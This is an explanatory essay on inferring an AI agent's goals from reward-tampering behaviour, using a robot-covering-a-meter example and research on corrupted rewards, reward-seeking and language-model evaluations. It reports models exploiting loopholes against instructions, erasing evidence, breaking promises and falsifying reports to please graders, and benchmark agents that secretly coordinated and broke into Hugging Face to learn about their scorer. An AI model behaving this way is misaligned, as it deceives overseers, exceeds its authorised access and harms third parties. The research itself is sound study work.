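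Another difficulty is that people don't form beliefs about complete sequences of states. Someone reviewing a program thinks about whether it is valid, simple and secure, not about every state of the computer that runs it. Lang and Forré therefore replace states with features. They assume that a person values a run by multiplying the strength of each feature by how much she likes that feature, then adding up the results. She judges an observation the same way, using the features she believes are there. They also assume the learner knows the features, how strongly each run has them, and what she believes. The learner must infer how much she likes each feature.

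A model of the human evaluator's beliefs is complete if her judgements leave no ambiguity in the returns. It is enough that the features of every possible run can be written as a weighted sum of the features she believes she saw in various observations. Her beliefs can be wrong, as long as they are varied enough to meet this condition.

In their example, a reviewer marks four pieces of code, one of which contains a security flaw that she doesn't notice. Since she never believes she is looking at a flaw, her marks don't show how she feels about flaws, and a reward that favours them fits just as well as one that punishes them. A fifth piece, with a flaw she does notice, resolves this. She still misjudges the first flawed piece, but the learner knows that she missed its flaw, so it treats her mark as a judgement of the code she thought she saw.

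The meter example needs the same remedy. If the designer shows the evaluator one run in which a second camera makes the cover obvious, her judgement of that run reveals the reward in *covered*. The learner can then correct for all the runs in which she was fooled, if it can recognise them. A thousand more runs with only the meter's readings would not reveal that reward if her suspicion stayed the same.

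Lang and Forré also loosen the requirement that the learner know the evaluator's beliefs. The learner can use a different model with more features, as long as it can reproduce every combination of returns and judgements that the true model allows. They call this covering the true model (unrelated to the cover on the meter). If the larger model is complete, it gives the correct returns. But a larger model can leave more ambiguity, because it allows for more possible evaluators. They suggest using a large AI model's internal representations as the features, a preliminary proposal that still needs testing.

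### Asking about a state from somewhere else

So far the evaluator has had beliefs that the learner could model. If the reward comes straight from the meter, there may be no such evaluator. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* starts from the result that, without assumptions about the meter's errors, the observed rewards are equally consistent with a true reward and its opposite. It uses this result to derive a bound on regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with an agent that knows the truth.

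To prove this, let all true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and add them up over t steps without discounting. A policy that earns x under one true reward earns t − x under the opposite one. Suppose the best and worst policies earn M and m under the original reward. Our policy's regret is then M − x. Under the opposite reward, the best policy earns t − m, so our policy's regret is (t − m) − (t − x) = x − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. Therefore, no policy's worst-case regret can be less than half the worst possible policy's.

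The paper shows that an agent that maximises observed reward can lose nearly everything in the worst case, and so can one that treats observed rewards as evidence and maximises its best estimate of the true reward. This holds even in an easy environment where the agent can always stay where it is, many states have high true rewards, and only a few are corrupted. With 100 states that might be corrupted, the loss can be 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. The second agent fails because it still has to decide which observed rewards look most trustworthy, and a corrupted state may produce exactly those.

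The paper attributes the problem to the robot learning about each state's reward only while it is in that state. In *covered*, the meter is covered and its report is false, and no feedback from other states contradicts it. The paper proposes decoupled feedback, which lets the robot learn about one state's reward while it is in another.

Suppose that in each state the robot also receives a person's evaluation of other states, described in words. While the meter is covered, the channel is broken and every evaluation arrives as a 1. The robot receives these reports about *covered*:

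| Where the robot is | Ordinary feedback about *covered* | Decoupled feedback about *covered* |
|---|---|---|
| *dirty* | none | 0 |
| *clean* | none | 0 |
| *covered* | 1 | 1 |

If the robot knows that at most one state corrupts its reports, it can work out the true reward from the decoupled reports, because the two zeros can't both be wrong. More generally, if at most q states corrupt the reports, the robot can learn every true reward in a finite expected time under two conditions. It must be able to reach any state in a bounded expected time, and it must also receive reports on each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. With more than 2q states reporting, a majority of the reports must be correct. The paper also proves that, under these conditions, the average regret of an agent maximising its estimate of true reward shrinks to zero.

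This result assumes that a report is wrong because of where the robot is when it receives the report, not because of what the report is about. A covered camera fits this assumption. The mistake made by the evaluators who misjudged the robot hand doesn't, because they would have misjudged that video wherever the robot was. If every state gives the same wrong report about *covered*, a majority vote will also be wrong.

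The paper uses this condition to compare ways of teaching an agent. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets it only if no reward is corrupted. Stories about good and bad behaviour can plausibly meet it because they can describe any state from almost anywhere. Careful human evaluation plausibly can too, because it can take place in a laboratory where the designers have checked the sensors.

Watching a person act is less reliable, because an action mostly reveals preferences about states that the person can soon reach. In one of the paper's examples, a robot in a certain state always sees the person choose the action that tends to keep them there. Either the person likes that state, or the robot's perception fails there and the person is trying to leave. The robot has no other source of evidence, so it accepts the simpler explanation, that the person likes the state, and stays forever. The example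 is more contrived than those for ordinary reinforcement learning, which suggests, according to the paper, that agents of this kind may be less vulnerable.

When a designer can't provide better feedback, the paper suggests using a quantilising agent, which chooses at random among all states whose observed reward is above some threshold instead of seeking the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupted and high rewards are plentiful, its average regret is at most about 0.06 per step. This works when false high rewards are much rarer than real ones. In the room, only *clean* and *covered* give a high sensor reward, so an agent choosing between them at random would pick *clean* only half the time.

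### When the agent runs the experiment

An agent that learns from rewards can gather better data itself. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that can test hypotheses about where its rewards come from, for example by sliding a sheet of paper between the magic box and the camera.

In the same experiment in E3, covering the meter in a dirty room should bring a reward of 0 if rewards track the room and 1 if they track the meter. The designer has connected the reward to the meter, so the robot receives 1. Suppose the robot initially considered the room hypothesis a million times more likely than the meter hypothesis, but allowed for a 1% chance of error in each reward under either one. Each reward of 1 from a covered meter multiplies the odds in favour of the meter hypothesis by 99. After three such rewards the two hypotheses are about equally likely, and after four the odds favour the meter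 hypothesis by 96 to 1.

The designer wanted a clean room, so for her this conclusion is wrong and the reward of 1 was a mistake. But the robot can only compare hypotheses by how well they predict the rewards it receives. The meter determines those rewards in every state, so the experiment is bound to favour the meter hypothesis.

The robot could keep the hypothesis about the room by adding that the reward channel is broken whenever the meter is covered. This version predicts the same rewards as the hypothesis about the meter, so no further experiment can separate them. Cohen and colleagues consider the idea that people wanted the reward itself to be sent, and write that "no observation can refute that". The robot's behaviour then depends on how its designers built it. If it maximises the rewards it expects to receive, it covers the meter under either hypothesis. If it maximises what it believes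 people wanted, its choice depends on which hypothesis it found more plausible before it had any data.

#### What the argument assumes

The argument doesn't apply to every learning system. It needs an agent and an environment with several properties:

- The agent plans ahead using hypotheses about the source of its reward, and it thinks of the hypothesis that the signal is what counts.
- It has no strong built-in preference for hypotheses about the outside world.
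- It weighs the costs and benefits of an experiment sensibly, and the experiment is cheap whichever hypothesis is true.
- It has some way to interfere with the signal.

The assumption that the robot would lose little by experimenting is substantial. In E3 the cover stays on forever, so a robot that tries it and turns out to want a clean room loses everything. Suppose instead that the robot could remove the cover in one step, and that it saw the reward for each step before choosing its next action. The table shows how probable the hypothesis about the meter must be for the experiment to be worthwhile, if the robot wants whatever its reward turns out to track.

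| Can the robot remove the cover? | Cleaning works 80% of the time | Cleaning works 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No | 98% | 53% |
| Yes | 88% | 17% |

The robot gains little from learning that covering the meter would work as well as cleaning if cleaning is easy, but if cleaning is hard, a fairly small suspicion that it would work is enough to make testing it worthwhile. The argument is therefore more worrying for agents with difficult tasks and reversible ways to tamper.

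To conclude that such an agent would endanger people, we must also assume that it could defeat their attempts to stop it and that protecting its reward is worth almost unlimited resources to it. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that outcompetes people for energy and leaves them none for growing food. In it, Cohen asks whether researchers could design advanced agents that avoid the paper's assumptions. The paper discusses several candidates, including agents that plan only for the short term, imitate people or avoid risk, and raises concerns about each.

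#### Does a trained agent want reward at all?

Alex Turner objected to this picture in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that in common training methods, reward is a number the training algorithm uses to strengthen whatever computations led to a rewarded action, not something the agent receives and learns to seek. If a robot earned rewards in E2 by responding to dirt, training strengthened those responses. This process doesn't require the robot to have a concept of reward, to form hypotheses about the meter, or to care which hypothesis is true.

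On this view, a robot that has never covered the meter has no particular reason to start. If it wants clean rooms and understands its own training, it may even have a reason not to, because the rewards from covering the meter would strengthen that behavior and the robot would gradually stop caring about dirt.

The objection is strongest against the assumption that an advanced agent will treat its goal as an unknown quantity to be inferred from rewards. Some agents are built to do roughly that. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes an agent that learns a predictive model of its rewards and chooses actions it predicts will be rewarding. For such an agent, reward plays the role that Cohen and colleagues give it. But the agent only observes rewards as they arrive and can't query the reward for an untried action, so its behaviour before it first covers the meter depends on how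 its model generalises from past rewards to a state it hasn't seen. The model could generalise to either the outcome reward or the sensor reward.

Another reply applies whatever the agent wants. If the robot covers the meter during training, even by accident, the algorithm strengthens covering because the reward is high. The language models that learned to write a trigger word for a faulty checker didn't need a theory of where their rewards came from. Turner's argument allows for this, since it is about what training strengthens. But the designer can rely on it only if the robot doesn't happen to cover the meter, or deliberately avoids doing so, before training has strengthened the habit.

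The objection also doesn't imply that the robot trained in E2 wants a clean room, because training there could also have strengthened responding to the meter or scrubbing out of habit. Cohen and colleagues expect a capable agent to notice this ambiguity and resolve it in favour of the signal. Turner expects training to have already settled it, in a way that depends on the agent's architecture and early experience.

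## What does tampering by a trained agent reveal about its goal?

Suppose an overseer puts a trained robot in E3 and the robot covers the meter. The sensor reward would explain this, because under that reward covering is worth 9 and cleaning 8.78. But a robot that wants a clean room would also cover the meter if it thought that doing so made the room clean. It might mistake the cover for the switch of a self-cleaning system. The robot can tell that it is in *covered* but still be wrong about how that state affects the room.

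Let q be the robot's probability that the room is clean when the meter is covered. A robot with the outcome reward expects 9q from covering the meter, so it covers the meter if 9q exceeds 8.78, which requires q to be above 97.6%. The threshold is lower when cleaning is harder.

| Chance that a cleaning attempt succeeds | Value of cleaning | How sure the robot must be before it covers |
|---|---|---|
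| 80% (E3) | 8.78 | 97.6% |
| 50% | 8.18 | 90.9% |
| 10% | 4.74 | 52.6% |
| 0% | 0 | any probability above 0 |

The same thresholds apply to a robot that has no false beliefs but wants both clean readings and a clean room, with weight w on the sensor reward and 1 − w on the outcome reward. Covering is worth 9w to this robot, and cleaning is still worth 8.78. So if the robot could easily have cleaned the room, tampering is stronger evidence that it wants clean readings.

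The strength of the evidence also depends on how common false beliefs are. Suppose the overseer thinks that 10% of robots trained this way want a clean reading and 90% want a clean room, and that 5% of those that want a clean room are sure that covering the meter cleans the room. If all the robots plan perfectly, 14.5% of them cover the meter, and 69% of these want a clean reading. An overseer who assumed that every robot knew that covering the meter doesn't clean the room would put that figure at 100%.

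Watching the robot in more rooms doesn't distinguish the outcome reward from the sensor reward if the robot's belief stays the same. A robot that has the outcome reward and is certain a covered room is clean values *covered* at 1 per step, the same value the sensor reward assigns, so it acts like a robot with the sensor reward in every room. An observer can determine the reward up to a constant from behaviour in E1 and E3 only if they know what the robot believes.

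### Any behaviour fits any goal

False beliefs are only one reason why an agent's choices may not match its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat the problem in general. They use "planner" to mean whatever turns an agent's reward into its policy, including the agent's biases and mistakes. Even an observer who knows the policy perfectly still has to split it into a planner and a reward.

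Their first theorem is that for every reward and every policy, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that policy. Here are some of the planner-reward pairs that explain a robot that covers the meter in E3.

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Sensor reward | Finds the best policy |
| Outcome reward | Finds the best policy, but mistakes *covered* for a clean room |
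| −1 for each step with a clean reading | Finds the worst policy |
| 1 for whatever the robot actually does, 0 for anything else | Takes the highest immediate reward |
| 0 for everything | Covers the meter whatever the reward is |

A robot that maximises the sensor reward and a robot that minimises the negative of that reward behave identically in every environment. Even Amin and Singh's experimenter, who can impose any dynamics, couldn't tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore describe this as a further kind of unidentifiability, which more environments may not resolve.

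A preference for simple explanations does little to rule out the last three pairs, which most people would reject as contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Given any such program, one can apply the planner to the reward to get the policy. A few more lines of code then turn the policy into a contrived pair, such as a reward of 0 and a planner that always outputs this policy. The contrived pairs are therefore nearly as simple as the simplest explanation of the behaviour. Negating both the planner and the reward also takes little code, so a sensible reward and its opposite are about equally simple.

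They also conjecture that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the contrived ones. It has to specify, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. They argue for this conjecture but do not prove it, relying partly on the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality.

The proved part also has a weakness, because it counts two explanations as comparable if their lengths differ by no more than some constant, and it assumes a "reasonable" programming language. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, a difference of 20 bits makes one explanation about a million times as likely as the other. Simplicity might then favour the sensible reward over its opposite, but in another language it could equally favour the opposite.

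People nonetheless judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others want and how they reason, and that these don't come from observation alone. An overseer who concludes that the robot wants a clean reading is making several of these assumptions: that the robot has a goal, pursues it competently, and knows what the cover does.

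### When the observer's model is slightly wrong

Assuming a standard planner rules out the contrived explanations, but the inference then depends on the planner's details. Some errors in those details are harmless. Skalse and Abate consider an observer who wants to learn only which policies are optimal and assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational. Her inference is still correct if the agent, like a clumsy robot, takes every action some of the time and the best actions most often, however it chooses among the rest.

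Tampering doesn't reveal a robot's goal if the robot may be misinformed about what tampering does. Suppose a soft-optimal robot with the outcome reward and λ = 1 is certain that covering the meter cleans the room. When the room is dirty in E3, it covers the meter on 48% of steps and cleans on 38%, although cleaning would serve its goal better. A robot that has the sensor reward and understands the cover chooses each action with exactly the same frequency.

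We can describe the misinformed robot's mistake as one about dynamics, because it expects the move from *dirty* to end in *clean* instead of *covered*. The observer assumes that the robot knows the true dynamics. Skalse and Abate prove that with this kind of mismatch, the reward she infers isn't guaranteed to have the right optimal policies under any dynamics, even those the robot believed in.

The reason is easiest to see with three sets of dynamics: A, which the observer assumes; B, which the agent acts on; and C, where someone will use the inferred reward. The theorem covers any model of behaviour that leaves successor redistribution open, as all the standard ones do. Two cases exhaust the possibilities:

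- If C differs from B, some pair of true rewards produces the same behaviour under B but calls for different policies under C. The observer infers the same reward in both cases, so she is wrong in at least one of them.
- If C is the same as B, it differs from A. The rewards that fit the behaviour under A then disagree about the best policy under C, and nothing in the data tells her which to choose.

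Like their other results on transfer, this one describes the worst case.

### Inferring the reward of a language model

Researchers who apply IRL to language models face the same choice of planner. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) treats the outputs of a model trained on human feedback as expert demonstrations. It then uses an approach similar to Ng and Russell's to learn a reward that separates non-toxic from toxic responses by a clear margin. The recovered rewards agreed closely with human judgements, but the paper lists non-identifiability among the weaknesses it found.

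The margin selects one of the many rewards that fit, without evidence that the model has that one. Agreement with human judgements doesn't show which reward the model has either, because a reward for harmless text and a reward for text that raters consider harmless give the same scores on text that people rate correctly.

*Learning from Failures* (2025) argues that such methods inherit the ambiguity of classical IRL, in part because they treat all pairs of preferred and rejected outputs alike. Its method turns failures into constraints that the recovered reward must satisfy, which provably eliminates some spurious candidates. Like E3, failures can be informative because candidate rewards that agree on ordinary outputs may disagree on failures. But failures reveal a model's goal only if the observer knows what the model understood. If a model repeats an insult without recognising it as one,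 IRL will count the output as evidence that the model's reward permits insults.

### Telling the agent, or asking it

A direct way to separate belief from preference is to tell the robot that covering the meter leaves the room dirty. A robot that wants a clean room and believes the warning will go back to cleaning, while one that wants a clean reading will keep covering the meter. If the warning corrects nine out of ten misinformed robots in the earlier example, about 96% of the robots still covering the meter want a clean reading, up from 69%.

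The warning has to lower the robot's confidence below its threshold. A robot that is 99% sure a covered room is clean has odds of 99 to 1, and in E3 it returns to cleaning once those odds fall below 40 to 1. For that to happen, it has to think the overseer is 2.5 times as likely to give the warning if it is true as if it is false. If cleaning works only 10% of the time, the odds must fall to 1.1 to 1, and the required factor rises to 89.

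Some tests of language models include a simpler warning, an instruction not to cheat. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* tested five models in four scenarios adapted from earlier studies, including a chess game and two situations in which the model faced shutdown. OpenAI's o3 exploited loopholes by far the most, often even when the instructions forbade it. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* reports similar cases from tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. An Anthropic agent used a loophole even though its instructions ruled out workarounds. An OpenAI agent ignored an instruction to use particular software, then added code to erase the evidence of how it had reached its answer.

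These instructions make it hard to argue that the models thought nobody would mind, and the erased evidence makes it harder still. But neither shows that the models were after a score. A model that cheats at chess may want to win the game, without any thought of being graded. The model learns from the instruction what the user wants, but both goals conflict with that.

A warning can also change behaviour for the wrong reason. If an agent wants approval, it may infer from a remark about the meter that someone is checking the meter, and it may clean until the check is over. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in language models. When the prompt stated what the grader preferred, one model took the statement for a trap and sided with the company's leadership instead. Another chose the users' preference because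 it thought graders would reward that choice.

Asking the agent why it acted runs into the same difficulty. Its answer is also behaviour, and a robot that wants approval has a reason to say it thought the room was clean. The agent may be more candid in its reasoning before it acts. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes experiments in which models received clues. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it.

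The written reasoning can still omit that a model is considering the grader. In evaluations designed to bring out this behaviour, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 from different stages of training reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts, but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. They also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

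### Agents with a false belief about their scorer

An incident in July 2026 shows how much an observer can get wrong by assuming that agents understand how they are scored. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. About 1,200 of them, meant to work in isolation, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning.

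Each agent had to attack a test program through a particular flaw and return a secret string as proof. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the string without attacking anything. Submitting it would have earned a perfect score, according to METR. But the agents had read the benchmark's paper and believed that a scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a string obtained in the wrong way, a check that OpenAI had not implemented.

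The agents had the winning string but spent days trying to make it look legitimately obtained and to find out how the scorer worked. Because they believed the scorer would check how they got the string, this behaviour fits agents that badly wanted to pass. An observer who assumed that they knew the real scoring rule would instead conclude that they didn't care about their scores. The agents' belief was sensible. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, a reader points out that the benchmark's public code does include such a check.

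METR used AI to label the motives that 100 agents expressed for joining the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Motive | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
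| Resetting the test program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30% by solutions or records of other attempts. The investigators had no time to check the labels in detail and note that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

The transcripts count against two innocent explanations. The first is that the agents thought the attack was part of their job. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found that agents often recognised their behaviour as unintended, and it found none that decided the attack was an intended part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The second is that the agents were still trying to do the task itself. Many were already confident that the task was impossible, and producing a transcript that only looks like a successful attack does not carry one out.

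It is less clear whose success the agents wanted. Many ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to get information for the others, which an agent that cared only about its own score would normally avoid. Yet some thought they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the string too early, and one reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent dropped a risky trick because it was over 90% sure that its existing answer would match the correct string, so it had more to lose than to gain. This looks like an agent maximising its chance of a pass, but the wish to help other agents also appears repeatedly in the transcripts.

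The tasks in the incident were impossible, which limits what one can conclude about ordinary tasks. A robot that can't clean the room covers the meter if it gives clean readings any weight, but in E3 it does so only if that weight exceeds 97.6%. So the incident is good evidence that these agents gave some weight to passing, but weak evidence that they would cheat on tasks they could do.

Telling the agents that nobody would read their transcripts could have revealed more about their goals. Agents that wanted only to pass should then have submitted the string and stopped, while agents with broader aims might have continued. METR couldn't try this on the model mainly responsible because it had no access to that model, and OpenAI said its own researchers had none either.

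### Two copies of a model with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the safety research group Apollo Research, ran an experiment that changed what a model believes its grader rewards. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which the model's behaviour depends on that belief. To measure it, they trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers one behaviour and the company's leadership another, while the other copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wants, not how AI models respond, so that the copies couldn't imitate an example.

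An earlier attempt changed the belief about one party at a time, and the results were impossible to interpret. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favored a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law, so it adopted the style. Its goal had not changed, but a new belief about one party had changed its belief about the other. Giving the two parties opposite preferences blocks this inference.

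The researchers applied the method to versions of o3 saved early and late in a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then can't finish its coding task without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise in about 300 attempts per condition.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
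|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The change of belief roughly doubled the odds that the early version would break a promise and multiplied them by 68 for the late version. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report, and in neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's preference influenced the model more as training went on, while the model's handling of conflicts between other parties, such as users and EU law, changed comparatively little.

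This design rules out more explanations than observing a single model can. A fixed habit of finishing tasks can't explain the late version's behaviour, because it would lead both copies to break promises at similar rates. The contrived planner that ignores its reward fails for the same reason. A belief that the leadership approved of broken promises can't explain the behaviour either, because the copy that broke promises most often had learned from the documents that the leadership wanted honesty. A model whose goal was to avoid the grader's approval, but which reliably acted against that goal, would still fit the results. We can exclude it only by assuming that models pursue their goals competently.

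The size of the effect is harder to interpret than its direction. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises to well below its original level, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that exposure to so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. They also tested the method on three models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in most cases, but on three of four evaluations the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, as the model they had started from already did. A single measurement therefore has no neutral zero point, so a comparison between two stages of training is more trustworthy.

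The same test shows that models that exploit loopholes differ in how far they follow their graders' preferences. The researchers tested two models that others had trained to exploit loopholes. The average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in the one based on Kimi K2.5. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can learn a narrow trick, such as always skipping difficult tests, without any general drive to please the grader, which is close to Turner's view of what training does.

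Their definition deliberately leaves open why a model follows its grader. One model might want approval for its own sake, while another might want it only to avoid being modified. The two behave alike as long as the grader has power over them. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to convince the model that the grader's verdict no longer has consequences, then see whether it still tries to please the grader.
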